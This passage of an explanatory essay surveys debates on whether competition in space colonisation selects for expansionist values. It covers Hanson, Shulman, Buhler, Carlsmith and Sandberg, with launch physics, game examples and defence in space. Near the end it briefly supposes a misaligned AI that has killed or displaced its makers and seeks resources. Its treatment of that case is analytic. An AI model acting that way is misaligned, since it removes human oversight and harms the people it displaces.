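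Suppose that in each generation, one variety of settler has one part in a million more surviving successors than another. The ratio of the first variety to the second grows by only three parts in a million over three generations, but by a factor of more than 10^43 over 100 million generations. The finite size of reachable space does little to prevent this compounding if the hops are short, because space still has room for more than a billion generations.

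This kind of selection would barely affect the Eudaimonian instructions. If the instructions reduced the number of successors by one part in a trillion per generation, a billion generations would lower the Eudaimonians' numbers relative to the Locusts' by only 0.1 percent. However, some colonies could lose the instructions by accident, and selection would not remove those colonies because they would do no worse than the others. Shulman answers that computers can compare redundant copies of the instructions and correct the errors.

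Armstrong and Sandberg's launch scheme avoids most of the generations of settlers. Automated machinery dismantles Mercury, which they estimate would take 31 years, and turns the material into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Fixed launchers, such as magnetic coilguns, then fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. The probes carry fuel only for braking. On arrival, a replicator builds its own solar collectors and sends probes to every star in the galaxy almost simultaneously. Settlers would reach nearly every star within two or three generations.

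| Launch speed | Galaxies within reach | Probes launched | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| 0.8c | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times assume that the collectors surround the Sun and turn a third of its output into usable energy, and that half of this energy reaches the probes. With a 500-ton replicator instead of the 30-gram one assumed here, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,000 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

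Armstrong and Sandberg reply to Hanson that selection has little opportunity to produce fast, wasteful expanders in so few steps. They also conclude that there would be no tendency to waste resources. This is less convincing, because two rivals could still race to launch first.

Hanson's 2008 chapter simply assumes that nobody can build a probe that reliably and quickly covers a million light-years in one trip. Part of the disagreement is about dust. Armstrong and Sandberg consider an unshielded probe with a cross-section of one square centimeter, traveling at 99 percent of the speed of light. Getting one such probe to the farthest galaxies would take about 31 launches, and they allow 40. But the number rises exponentially with the density of dangerous particles, and at ten times the density it would be in the hundreds of trillions. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable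 parts of the design. Better shielding might solve the dust problem. If it didn't, settlers would have to make shorter trips, and expansion would again take many generations.

The forum post about probes that multiply in flight compares the scheme with Hanson's wave and reaches a conclusion closer to Hanson's. Its author considers it a waste for a probe to spend most of its journey inert. Suppose someone launches inert probes to every galaxy, and a rival invents multiplying probes 10,000 years later. If both travel at the same speed, the inert probe lands first but has only 10,000 years to spread before the rival's probes arrive all over the galaxy. In that time, it could claim at most about 4 percent of a disk the size of the Milky Way's.

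The direct launchers could respond by aiming at many points in each galaxy. Roughly 100 well-spaced landings would cover most of the disk within the 10,000 years, if their local probes were also very fast and needed little time to build. At 0.99c, a hundred times as many launches would take about ten days of the Sun's output instead of 2.3 hours. The greater problem for the scheme is the post's suggestion that probes could carry whole societies that do research and reproduce on the way. Selection could then continue during the flight, but only if the probes could spare the energy to accelerate new material to their own speed.

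### Patience, motives and threats

In the comments, Hanson largely accepted Shulman's argument, with two conditions. The patient settlers must control a large part of the frontier at the start. They must also compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use a star for their own purposes only once it is too far behind the frontier to matter. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

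The reply seems right about patience, but it assumes that a machine's makers can give it the values they intend. The wait may also be shorter than it seems, since a colony that has fallen far behind can stop racing long before the colonies at the frontier do. Hanson's condition about the starting share is harder to avoid, because a small group of Eudaimonians would remain small however patient it was.

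Another commenter asked why anyone would send happiness to distant galaxies when they gain nothing from it and plain replicators are easier to build. Shulman replied that the first launches would require mobilizing huge resources, and that few people would rally behind Locusts. Probes with a further purpose could offer their backers scientific information and a buffer against aliens. Nearby colonies might also send back raw materials on journeys lasting millions of years.

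Armstrong and Sandberg's figures weaken this reply. If a few hours of sunlight can power the whole project, a society that already has the solar collectors doesn't need to mobilize. A small faction with an unpopular goal could do it, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect such groups to come closer to being able to as the energy available to a civilization grows. So although direct launches leave selection less time to work, they also make it easier for a few Locusts to enter the race.

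The same commenter worried that settlers might have to devote all their resources to defense. Shulman thought the distances between stars would make attacks difficult. Constant danger might rule out very slow plans, such as spreading a star system's energy use over trillions of years because computing takes less energy at lower temperatures. But the settlers could still use their resources quickly for computation and get some of the value before anyone took those resources away.

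Others asked whether anyone knows how to specify welfare for a machine. Shulman treated choosing a goal and having probes carry it as separate problems. Others also asked whether the probes themselves might suffer. He argued that probes consist mostly of propulsion, fuel and shielding, so they have little room for minds compared with the worlds they would later build.

The Eudaimonians may be unable to copy some tactics. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* argues that an altruistic side can't credibly threaten mutual destruction, and illustrates the problem with a game between a cautious player and a ruthless one. Each player gets 3 points for winning and nothing if both lose. If the other side wins, the cautious player gets 2 points and the ruthless player gets none. Each in turn may press a button that gives the presser a 60 percent chance of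 winning, with a 40 percent chance that both lose. If neither presses it, each has an even chance of winning.

The ruthless player would press the button, since pressing is worth 1.8 points on average and waiting is worth 1.5. The cautious player moves first and can foresee this. For the cautious player, pressing is worth 1.8 points and passing is worth 1.2, so the best choice is to surrender for a certain 2, which lets the ruthless player win without taking any risk.

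The result depends on the cautious side getting some value from its rival's victory. Eudaimonians would get some if the Locusts' territory contained a little happiness. If it contained more misery than happiness, they would prefer an empty universe and would have no such reason to surrender. A respondent in the exchange also doubted that strongly Locust-like values would be common and expected the parties to negotiate fairly easily. Even so, the game shows that equally fast probes don't guarantee an equal share.

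### What remains of the selection argument

Shulman's argument most weakens the second of the five premises, that differences in values affect how fast settlers expand. Among settlers willing to wait, final goals make almost no difference to speed. Selection would still remove settlers who won't wait, and some values may forbid waiting or copying a rival's methods.

The fifth premise, that settlement lasts long enough for differences to build up, becomes doubtful if probes can fly directly to distant galaxies. If they can only make short hops, the premise mostly holds. The case doesn't challenge the first premise, since it begins with two civilizations that want different things. It also doesn't challenge the fourth, that there is competition for space, because the Locusts keep their half and a civilization that stays at home loses the rest of the universe to whoever goes.

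The Eudaimonians can succeed only if the third premise, inheritance, holds. Natural selection needs only a loose resemblance between generations, but the Eudaimonians need more, because an instruction that no colony uses during the race has to remain intact through every copy until it is time to follow it.

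## Settlers whose values make them hesitate (Buhler, 2023; Carlsmith, 2025)

Shulman's Eudaimonians can keep up with the Locusts because nothing in their values stops them from acting like Locusts until the race is over. Other settlers may want to think hard about the risks before leaving, or may refuse to use the fastest method if it would hurt anyone.

In 2023, the researcher Jim Buhler named the general selection argument the Grabby Values Selection Thesis. The thesis is that some values suit a race for space better than others, so, all else equal, we should expect those values to be more common among the civilizations and AI systems that grab the most space. Buhler calls this trivially true. For example, people who love spreading for its own sake will presumably settle more of space than people who regard their own presence there as pollution.

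The thesis leaves open how large the effect is. If the people who worry about pollution ended up with 49 percent of the territory instead of half, the thesis would be true but hardly matter. If they ended up with a millionth of it, their values would have almost no influence on the future.

Buhler gives two reasons to expect strong selection within a civilization. First, advanced AI could greatly speed up competition between groups. Second, many people today, in what Hanson has called the "dream time", can survive with almost any values, but that may end once survival depends on keeping up with rivals.

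The main reason to expect weak selection, which also underlies Shulman's contest, is that agents with very different values could settle space first and pursue their aims later. Even people who see settlement as pollution could claim a galaxy to keep it clean. Buhler accepts that this argument works for some values, but puts less weight on the hope that advanced civilizations would all discover the same moral truth, because nothing guarantees that the correct values would also be competitive.

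### Counting only the good

Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, argues that people who want to prevent suffering can't put their concerns off so easily. Buhler compares two groups competing for the same planet, star system or larger region: a humane group that wants to create happiness and prevent suffering, and positive utilitarians, who count happiness as good but nothing as bad. Both could fill a great many star systems with happy lives, but the power to do that brings a risk of causing suffering through accidents, wars or misused technology, which gives only the humane group a reason to slow down.

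Buhler measures the difference with a "disvalue penalty". Suppose settlers who only maximized happiness would cause 3 units of suffering for every 10 units of happiness, and that one unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness. The humane group's penalty is then 3/10, and the positive utilitarians' is zero.

Suppose a more careful method of settlement reduced the suffering per star system from 3 units to 1. Each system would then be worth 9 units to the humane group instead of 7, so the group would give up as much as 22 percent of its territory to use that method. For a civilization that expands as a sphere, that means expanding about 8 percent more slowly. The positive utilitarians wouldn't give up any territory. If the suffering exceeded 10 units per system, the humane group would prefer not to expand, unless it expected others to fill the space with something worse.

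This trade makes sense only if the nearest rivals are far away. If both groups leave from the same star, settlers who are 8 percent slower get almost nothing. The humane group can foresee this, and by its own standards it would do better to use the fast method during the race and the careful one afterward. So the argument needs reasons why the humane group can't do this.

Buhler gives several independent reasons why humane settlers might hesitate. They may not be patient enough. They have to plan how to avoid wars before they meet anyone who might fight them. The software that runs the settlement might itself suffer, in which case the harm would happen during the race to settle space. Humane settlers also have more to fear from errors and sabotage, because a small mistake may turn a system designed to create happiness into one that creates suffering. Finally, people who care a lot about suffering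 today tend to doubt that anyone should settle space, and Buhler expects the same of our successors and of aliens, at least to some extent.

The humane group could instead join the other group's expedition and argue for caution. Buhler expects that those who pushed hard for it would slow the project and lose their places, until only the compliant ones remained.

### What a delay costs

Several of these reasons come down to spending time before departure. Suppose a civilization spends 10,000 years, about twice as long as recorded history, working out how to avoid causing suffering. It then expands in every direction at almost the speed of light. At the time when it would otherwise have filled a sphere with a radius of *R* light-years, a delay of *d* years leaves its frontier *d* light-years short. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the sphere that it loses is

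**1 − (1 − *d*/*R*)³, or about 3*d*/*R* when *d* is much smaller than *R***

If a civilization spent 10,000 years thinking before expanding at close to the speed of light, it would lose 0.003 percent of the volume of a sphere with a radius of a billion light-years. At half the speed of light, it would lose half as much, because its frontier would cover half the distance in those 10,000 years.

| Delay before launch | Share of the sphere lost | Permanent slowdown with the same effect |
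|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.00003% | 1 part in 10 million |
| 10,000 years | 0.003% | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 million years | 3% | 1% |
| 100 million years | 27% | 10% |

Waiting could even gain territory if the civilization used the time to improve its probes. Over a billion light-years, going from 98 to 99 percent of the speed of light saves about ten million years, so almost any amount of research would be worth it. A commenter on the forum post *To reduce astronomical waste* accepted this reasoning for someone who is alone in the universe or can speak for everyone, but pointed out that otherwise people would hurry to launch before others with different values could.

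A delay matters more when rival settlers are closer. Suppose two civilizations start 100 million light-years apart, spread at the same speed, close to that of light, and divide a much larger region, each keeping what it reaches first. If one waits 10,000 years longer than the other, its share falls from 50 percent to 49.995 percent. If they start only 10 light-years apart, a delay of five years cuts its share to 25 percent, and a delay of ten years leaves it with nothing beyond its home. Two factions on the same planet start with almost no distance between them, so the one that leaves later may find every star taken.

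Hesitating before launch barely affects selection between distant civilizations, but within a civilization, groups that hesitate can lose out entirely to rivals that launch sooner. A civilization with no internal rivals could therefore think for a very long time before launching without losing much.

### Caution that outlasts the launch

A civilization loses much more territory if caution slows every step of its expansion than if caution only delays the start. Expanding 1 percent more slowly loses it as much of the billion-light-year sphere as waiting ten million years before setting out.

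Not everything on Buhler's list has this effect. Settlers can do much of their planning for meetings with other civilizations before launch or while the probes are in flight. Guarding against errors may also take few resources, if Shulman is right about error correction. Dealing with suffering caused by the method of settlement is harder to put off, because the suffering will already have happened by the time the race is over.

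Buhler notes that something like punishment may be a useful way to get minds to do many tasks. Suppose the fastest software for building up a new colony learns through real pain. Humane settlers could design a painless version, and if it worked just as well, they would lose only the time spent designing it. But if the painless version made each colony take 1 percent longer to build, a colony in the worked example of Hanson's wave would stay 202 years at its star instead of 200, and its lineage would be about 2,900 years behind after crossing the galactic disk. Settlers who fly directly to distant galaxies would face this delay only two or three times, so they would fall a few years behind.

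A commenter on Buhler's thesis compared technological progress to climbing a mountain. If many paths lead to the summit, settlers whose values rule out one path can take another. If the only path involves creating minds that suffer, settlers who refuse to take it never reach the summit, and those who take it can dominate them. We don't know which is true, partly because we don't know what kinds of software can suffer.

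Another commenter suggested that something like small black holes could bring even mildly expansionist civilizations close to the speed of light. If so, refusing the fastest method would matter less.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from mathematical proofs that, in some games, the second player has no winning strategy, because the first player could steal it and win. Paul Christiano (2019) applied the idea to competition with AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence means resources and power that they can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

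Christiano meant this as a premise for other arguments and did not claim that it always holds. In the comments, Wei Dai, who writes about AI and decision theory, suggested that it is really a goal to work toward. Even with an equal share of influence, people might not get most of what they want, for example if timing matters.

Wei Dai also objected that people make mistakes. An AI assistant that defers to its users may carry out their bad plans, and the users may not understand a rival's subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that users don't need to understand every step. They can tell the assistant to gain flexible influence and make sure they stay in control of it. This answers the point about understanding as long as the assistant does what they ask. But Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good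 idea at the time.

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive a long competition even if engineers learn to give AI exactly the goals they intend. He distinguished two problems that people often confuse.

In some races, every participant would like to stop. Two countries may build up arms because each fears the other, though both would rather spend the money on something else. Settlers who burn the cosmic commons are in the same position if they want to use the resources later. Carlsmith admits that agreements to stop are easier to describe than to reach, but is optimistic about many of these cases, partly because better technology may help the parties make commitments that others can trust.

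The other problem is a rival who wants the race itself. Carlsmith first imagines a competition between someone who wants to create as much happiness as possible and an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Both want to use the galaxies later, so they could agree not to burn them for a 1 percent gain in speed. A Locust has no later use for a galaxy, so an agreement to stop burning resources would only take away what it wants. Nor would it hold back because its rivals did.

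Whether a bargain is possible depends on what the Locusts want. Shulman's Locusts care only about expanding quickly, so they might trade the galaxies behind the frontier to anyone who could help them expand faster. The Locusts in Carlsmith's talk also want to consume resources for its own sake, so they would have no reason to leave anything behind to trade.

### Strategies that good agents can't or won't copy

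Carlsmith lists several more ways strategy-stealing could fail. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer strategies available. How much it loses depends on how often those methods work. But a reputation for honesty can be an advantage, because others will make deals with an honest agent that they wouldn't make with a known cheat.

The most competitive strategy might also require suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from the success of liberal societies over roughly the past century, because people have tried only a few of the possible political systems. Advanced technology could make some of the others far more effective than they would be today.

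Good agents may also have to protect dependents, such as fragile biological humans, while a rival with no one to protect can put all its resources into competing. This burden would be heaviest at the start, when all the contestants live in one solar system. A civilization that owned a thousand galaxies could protect the humans at home with a tiny fraction of its resources, as long as attackers didn't have a large advantage over defenders.

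Some agents may not mind if their descendants have different values, so they keep the resources that others use to prevent change. If error correction takes few resources, this advantage is small. But Carlsmith also describes a more gradual process, in which agents first seek power as a means and then come to value it for its own sake. If that gives them a slight advantage, selection can repeatedly favor those who value power a little more, and settlers who set out as Eudaimonians could have Locusts as descendants.

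Agents that don't reflect also avoid the disadvantages of reflecting. They may use a method that causes terrible suffering without asking whether it does, even though the answer would horrify them. A commenter on the talk thought that a race to launch probes might disadvantage people who want to reflect. Judging by the figures for delay, this is probably mostly a danger when rivals are close together. Carlsmith adds that some values may be easier to persuade people of than others, regardless of how well those who hold them travel through space.

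An audience member objected that agents with bad values can have such handicaps too, since they might also refuse to do certain things or need to protect someone. Carlsmith agreed that it was a bit of a cheat to pick the most competitive rival from all possible value systems, and saw this as a reason for hope, because real competition might never produce that rival. A few of the failures are harder to dismiss this way, since an agent with strong moral constraints would be at a disadvantage against many kinds of ruthless rival.

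### A universe of Locusts

How bad it would be for the most competitive agents to win depends on what their lives would be like. In the usual picture, competition removes consciousness, joy and everything else that doesn't help an agent grow, leaving a universe of efficient machines that is worth nothing. The outcome could be worse than worthless if the machines suffered.

Carlsmith thinks this picture may be too bleak. Locusts competing with one another would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep getting more intelligent. If any sufficiently sophisticated mind with a basic model of itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Carlsmith is less confident that it would contain pleasure and beauty. Locusts might cooperate when it helped them compete, but they would have no reason to be kind to the weak. Their world might still be as varied as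 an ecosystem, with new strategies appearing all the time.

When an audience member asked whether Locusts would need to be intelligent, Carlsmith said that a simple replicator could take over if nothing smarter opposed it, much as a virus can kill a person, but that intelligence would probably be an advantage if there were a lot of competition. He compared such a future to nature, which some people love and others consider mostly suffering.

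Carlsmith still rejects letting unrestrained competition run its course, because he finds it too plausible that it would end very badly. On this view, the best futures would need some limits on competition, at least with Locust-like agents, even though whoever enforced them might become a tyrant. A commenter on the talk was less worried, estimating that leaving Locusts alone would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent. That estimate relies on the commenter's view that defenders in space could probably hold what they had.

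### Disagreement about the strength of selection

Buhler argues that if the selection is strong, the most expansionist humans and the most expansionist aliens would probably both care little about suffering, so it would matter less which of them filled our region. That would weaken the case for settling space in the expectation that humans would do it better than aliens. People who want to prevent suffering on a vast scale would also have more reason to act now, since their successors may not share the concern.

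A commenter, CMD, thought this went too far. Nobody has measured the selection effect, and CMD was reluctant to treat any single factor as dominant because the distant future is so hard to predict. Even strong selection doesn't usually make things alike, since biological and cultural evolution have both produced great variety. Charlie Guthmann replied that nearly every species is selfish or cares only about close relatives, however much they differ otherwise. This is a good reason to think that selection could weaken one particular concern everywhere, but it doesn't show that humans and aliens would become equally good or bad overall, because their other values could still differ enormously.

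Selection might also favor humane values in some circumstances. A commenter called dotsam cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a society needs tolerance, respect for truth and openness to criticism to keep creating knowledge. Dogmatic societies can't correct their errors, so they would eventually fall behind. This argument would be weaker in Hanson's wave, because the colonists there already know nearly all the useful technology. A society could also welcome criticism of its engineering while ignoring the suffering that its engineering caused.

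Will Aldred suggested that agents who cared most about suffering might decide to destroy everything within reach so that nobody could suffer there. They might do this by setting off vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light, so nobody could outrun it. Buhler hadn't considered this, but thought that selection for such values would be more complex and fragile than selection against caution. These agents would take territory away from everyone else, but nobody would live there afterward, including anyone who shared their values.

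Another commenter, Maxime Riché, suggested that if few powerful agents cared about suffering, there might be less of the kind caused by conflicts involving agents who do care. Buhler agreed that this could happen if the winners were merely indifferent to suffering, but pointed out that indifference wouldn't prevent suffering caused by accident or as a side effect of their work.

A commenter on Buhler's original thesis challenged the strength of selection most directly, guessing that it is extremely weak between civilizations and fairly weak within them. Our own civilization is the only evidence available. The people trying to gain control of advanced AI seemed to the commenter more power-hungry than average, but not drastically so, and a government takeover of the AI projects could reverse even that difference. Strong selection would need many different agents competing for a long time, with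 the winners gaining influence or multiplying.

Buhler replied that the competition has hardly begun, because nobody is racing to settle space yet. Suppose an advanced AI stays under human control, doesn't lock in anyone's values, and helps different groups in proportion to their size. One group wants to expand as fast as possible, and another only if it can do so safely. Buhler expects the reckless group to win if they race separately, and expects those who insist on safety to be gradually pushed out if the cautious group joins the reckless project. This selection might take many rounds of competition if the groups settle the galaxy one star at a time, but it could happen in a single round if they launch directly from a shared home.

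## Two factions racing from the same planet (Sandberg, 2018)

Anders Sandberg's *Space races* works out who would win if rival factions launched directly from the same planet. If each side knows what the other is doing, the faction with more resources reaches every target first, until both sides hit the highest speed a probe can survive.

### Probes or fuel

Sandberg assumes that settlers can turn mass completely into energy. A faction with resources *R* makes a fraction *f* of them into probes and uses the rest to launch those probes. The energy available for launching is (1 − *f*)*Rc*². Accelerating the probes takes (γ − 1)*fRc*², where γ (gamma) is a standard measure in relativity that equals 1 at rest and grows without limit as speed approaches that of light. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/*f*, and therefore

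**v = c√(1 − f²)**

The table applies this to a faction whose resources weigh as much as 1,000 probes.

| Share made into probes | Number of probes | γ | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 1.1 | 0.44c |
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 0.87c |
| 20% | 200 | 5 | 0.98c |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 0.995c |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 0.99995c |

Cutting the fleet from 500 probes to 100 makes it 15 percent faster. Cutting it from 100 to 10 adds only half a percent.

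Braking adds a great deal of mass because a probe has to carry the fuel to stop. With a perfect rocket, which turns fuel entirely into light, a probe launched at 0.87c must weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload. With a fusion rocket, the ratio is about 64,000 by Sandberg's formula, so a 30-gram replicator would need a probe of almost two tons.

Heavy probes are also more likely to survive collisions with dust. Sandberg treats a grain of 2.5 micrograms as a plausible hazard, and assumes that a probe breaks up if the impact carries enough energy to break all its chemical bonds. A diamond probe would have to weigh at least 3.4 kilograms to survive hitting such a grain at 0.87c. The two-ton fusion probe is well above that minimum, but a 30-gram replicator with a perfect rocket weighs only about 110 grams, which is too light.

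At 0.87c, collisions with the thin gas between the stars would deliver 46 kilowatts per square meter to a probe, more than 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A cube one meter wide would reach the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor (γ) of about 12, while a needle-shaped probe one meter long could go up to about 96 before reaching it. This heating therefore limits a probe's speed, but the exact limit depends on engineering that nobody has done.

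### Why the richer faction wins everywhere

Suppose two factions want the same 100 stars, all of them 1,000 light-years away. One has the resources of 1,000 probes and the other has 500. The richer faction launches 100 probes with a γ of 10. The poorer one can give its 100 probes a γ of only 5, so they reach every star 16 years after the richer faction's.

Even if one faction had only 1 percent more resources than the other, or 50.2 percent of the combined total, it would win all 100 stars. It would reach each one about five weeks before its rival.

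The faction with 500 could change that by surprising its rival. It could give up on 60 of the stars and send one probe to each of the other 40 with a γ of 12.5. If its rival had spread its resources evenly, the poorer faction would win those 40. But if the richer faction knew which 40, it could send its own probes there with a γ of 12.6 and have enough left to settle the other 60 unopposed. The poorer faction's best chance is to keep its targets secret or choose them at random.

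A shared speed limit reduces the richer faction's advantage even without secrecy. If no probe can survive above a γ of 5, both factions can send probes to all 100 stars at that speed, and the richer one can't use its surplus to arrive sooner. The result then depends on launch dates and accidents. The richer faction can still send several probes to each star, while the poorer one may have to accept riskier probes or targets.

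Such a limit might be easy to reach, and once factions reached it, extra resources would no longer decide the race. If dust or heat held everyone to 0.99c, a faction with 1 percent of the sunlight could still power Armstrong and Sandberg's whole launch in about ten days. Over a billion light-years, chance would probably matter more than that delay.

### When a later launch arrives first

A faction can also win by leaving later with faster probes. If the early probes travel at *v*₁ and the late ones at *v*₂, the late ones reach a target at distance *L* first as long as the delay *d* satisfies

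**L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d**

Going from 0.5c to 0.6c saves 333 years on a trip of 1,000 light-years, so a faction could spend three centuries improving its engines and still arrive first. To the nearest star system, about 4.2 light-years away, the same improvement saves only 1.4 years. Over a billion light-years, even a speed gain of one part in a billion would justify waiting a year.

Factions whose technology is still improving therefore have a reason to wait. But if both wait until engines can't get any better, the richer faction wins. The poorer one can predict this, so it has a reason to launch early and in secret.

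A faction could also use the delay to gather resources. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and sends its probes straight to a destination 200 light-years away. They travel at 0.83c and arrive after 240 years. The other group has the remaining 20 percent, so its probes could travel at only 0.55c, and the direct trip would take 361 years. It instead settles nearby space first, where each cubic light-year holds 0.004 solar systems' worth of material, and then uses everything it has gathered to send probes to the destination at a higher speed. It arrives after 214 years, 26 years before the first group.

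The second group does best if it gathers for about 12 years, which brings in nearly five solar systems' worth of material and lets it finish the trip at almost the speed of light. If it gathers for less than 7 years, it is too slow. After 40 years, even a probe moving at the speed of light would arrive too late.

Sandberg calls this a major strategic mistake by the first group, which could have sent faster probes to the same nearby sites, claimed them, and then launched for the distant target. The example therefore shows that who wins the race for distant stars depends on who controls the nearby ones, not that the poor can usually beat the rich.

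The calculation also assumes that the second group can use new material immediately. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate that this would take about 40 years, which would use up all the time the group has. The problem disappears over longer distances. In a race of 2 million light-years at the same starting speeds, the second group could spend up to about 400,000 years gathering material.

Slower settlers would benefit from stopping on the way even without a rival. A lineage of probes that set out at 0.5c and stopped every billion years to gather material and get back up to speed could go 86 percent farther through expanding space than a single launch could. Values could change at each stop, but there would be very few stops compared with the millions of generations in Hanson's wave.

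### The contest at home

If resources at launch decide the race, most of the selection between the factions happens before either leaves the planet. A faction with a narrow lead at home can end up owning every star, so small differences don't need thousands of generations to build up.

This affects which values do well. A faction could become the richest through better AI, a larger economy or more allies, none of which requires a love of expansion. To win the stars, it only has to want them enough to join the race. If the richest faction preferred to stay home, the stars would go to the richest of those that didn't. Commitment also matters, because a faction with 60 percent of the resources that spends half of them at home would lose to one that puts its entire 40 percent into the race.

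Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, makes a similar argument in a 2025 forum post, *3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future*. In the first stage, someone might gain control of Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the solar system, where the prize is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The contest moves to the galaxy only if the second stage also ends without a winner. Stone guesses that the first stage settles about 70 percent of the long-term future and the second about 30 percent, which leaves almost nothing for the third.

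The second stage matters so much to Stone because a swarm can expand itself, with collectors powering the mining that supplies material for more collectors. In Stone's model, a first mover's array is about 80 times its original size after four years. A rival that started then would have to invest $40 billion to match the first mover's initial $500 million. The leader could also put its collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade its rivals' collectors. *How to make the future better* describes the same danger, that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by taking unowned resources in the solar system, without any military action.

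Stone compares a faction that heads straight for Alpha Centauri with one that builds a swarm at home first. The second would launch its main wave of probes sooner and could interfere with the first one's mission. The second faction is using Sandberg's gathering strategy, with the Sun as the nearby resource.

Several readers doubted that the second stage would be so important. One reader, Tom, thought the economy on Earth still had so much room to grow that a leading power could become unbeatable without going to space. Stone accepted that Tom might be right, but suggested that growth on Earth would eventually slow and that a first mover might be able to block others from reaching space. *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, examines a version of this blocking scenario in which debris makes some orbits practically unusable.

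Another reader argued that no faction with the necessary technology would let a rival grow unopposed for a year. Stone replied that a weaker power might put everything into space while the leaders concentrated on Earth. A third reader doubted that anyone could do this secretly, since it would take an effort larger than the Apollo program. These objections weaken the case for a sudden takeover by an outsider, but one faction could still gain control before launch. Tom's objection would only make that happen sooner.

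The estimate for the third stage looks too low. Stone admits it may be a minority view, and that William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat races to other star systems as important. Sandberg's speed limit is a good reason to agree with them. If several factions shared the Sun's energy and each had enough to reach the limit, the race for the stars would still be undecided when they departed.

### Can anyone take a claimed star?

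Like Hanson, Sandberg assumes that whoever reaches a star first keeps it. The argument is that settlers who can turn matter into energy can also use a scorched-earth defense, destroying what they own before an invader can take it. The invader would have spent resources on the attack and gained nothing.

The threat works only if the invader believes it and the defenders have time to carry it out. Defenders who cared about the inhabitants of a star system might prefer to surrender it. Sandberg also makes an exception for invaders who want something other than resources. For example, a threat to burn a galaxy would hardly deter Carlsmith's Locusts.

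Carlsmith is surprised by how often people say they are confident that war in space favors the defender. If it doesn't, everyone else may have to build up weapons against the Locusts. No treaty could end that arms race, because these Locusts enjoy building weapons.

The commenter on the talk who was less worried about Locusts put the chance that defense has the advantage in most respects at about 80 percent, for much the same reason as Hanson, which is that invaders have so far to travel. But the commenter also gave the major counterargument that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge, and defenders would then have to do without them. The commenter put the odds that vacuum decay is possible at about 40 percent, but counted it as a separate danger.

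Wiblin's *War in space* (2026) uses an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge to explain the physics behind the defender's advantage. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy could combine the power of its stars into a laser that would destroy the Earth in a fraction of a second, with no warning. But Andromeda is 2.5 million light-years away, so the attacker's information would be 5 million years out of date by the time the beam arrived. The beam could hit stars and planets, but not habitats that changed course at random.

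Missiles could correct their aim on the way, but at 90 percent of the speed of light they would give the defender up to about 250,000 years of warning, and a small push would make them miss. Invasion ships would have to brake, which would make them visible for thousands of years.

Most of these advantages come from distance, but two factions from the same planet may be fighting over nearby stars. An attacker 100 light-years away would have information only 200 years out of date when its laser struck. The defender also needs time to prepare. Stone thinks attackers would probably have the advantage when two groups arrive at a star within a few years of each other, and that even a primitive swarm might take about 20 years to build. After that, Stone guesses, a defender could hold off an attacker of the same size with a fifth of its energy.

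If that is roughly right, arriving at a star five weeks early isn't enough to secure it. In the earlier example, with stars 1,000 light-years away and the leading probes at a γ of 10, a faction would need about 2.2 times its rival's resources to arrive 20 years ahead. Over a million light-years, 1 percent more resources would put it a century ahead. "First come, first served" is therefore a better assumption for distant galaxies than for the stars around the Sun, where a close race could end in fighting.

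A faction with enough of a head start can settle galaxies that its rivals can never reach, so those galaxies need no defense.

If defenders do have a lasting advantage, the first division of the stars could be permanent. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* says that owners might trade or give away star systems, but predicts that the final distribution will depend heavily on the first. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that the values of those who gain power during the transition to human-level AI could last just as long, because technology would let them live indefinitely or choose their successors' values. If both are right, the contest on the home planet would be the only round of selection.

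### How much the race wastes

Sandberg finds that even very fast expansion need not use up much of what it reaches. One solar system has enough resources to launch the probes at a γ of 2. At a γ of 100 million, the faint radiation left over from the big bang would become a hazard, but if settlers could survive it, they would have to harvest a region with a radius only 464 times as large. That is about a hundred million solar systems' worth of material, or one part in a hundred trillion of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe.

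The two exceptions are dust thick enough to destroy nearly every probe and a race in which both sides have reached the speed limit. Each additional probe is then another small chance of winning, and because Sandberg's settlers can convert mass to energy at will, they could use up whole star systems to launch more. This kind of waste is therefore most likely when neither side can win by being faster. A faction that knows it will lose every race has little reason to put resources into one.

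Conflict after landing could waste far more than the launches did if it pushed settlers to use their resources early. Sandberg cites an earlier argument that resources could be worth up to 10³⁰ times more if their owners save them for the far future. To prevent this waste, the factions would need to agree on rules before they lose contact.

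## A misaligned AI that has displaced its makers

Sandberg's factions all want to expand into space. An AI that has killed or displaced the people who built it might want something else, and it isn't obvious that it would ever leave its home planet. The usual argument that it would is that resources are useful for almost any goal. Competition among AI systems might also favor those that seek more resources, and a civilization with no wish to expand could accidentally build a machine that does.

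### Why a goal on Earth could lead to space

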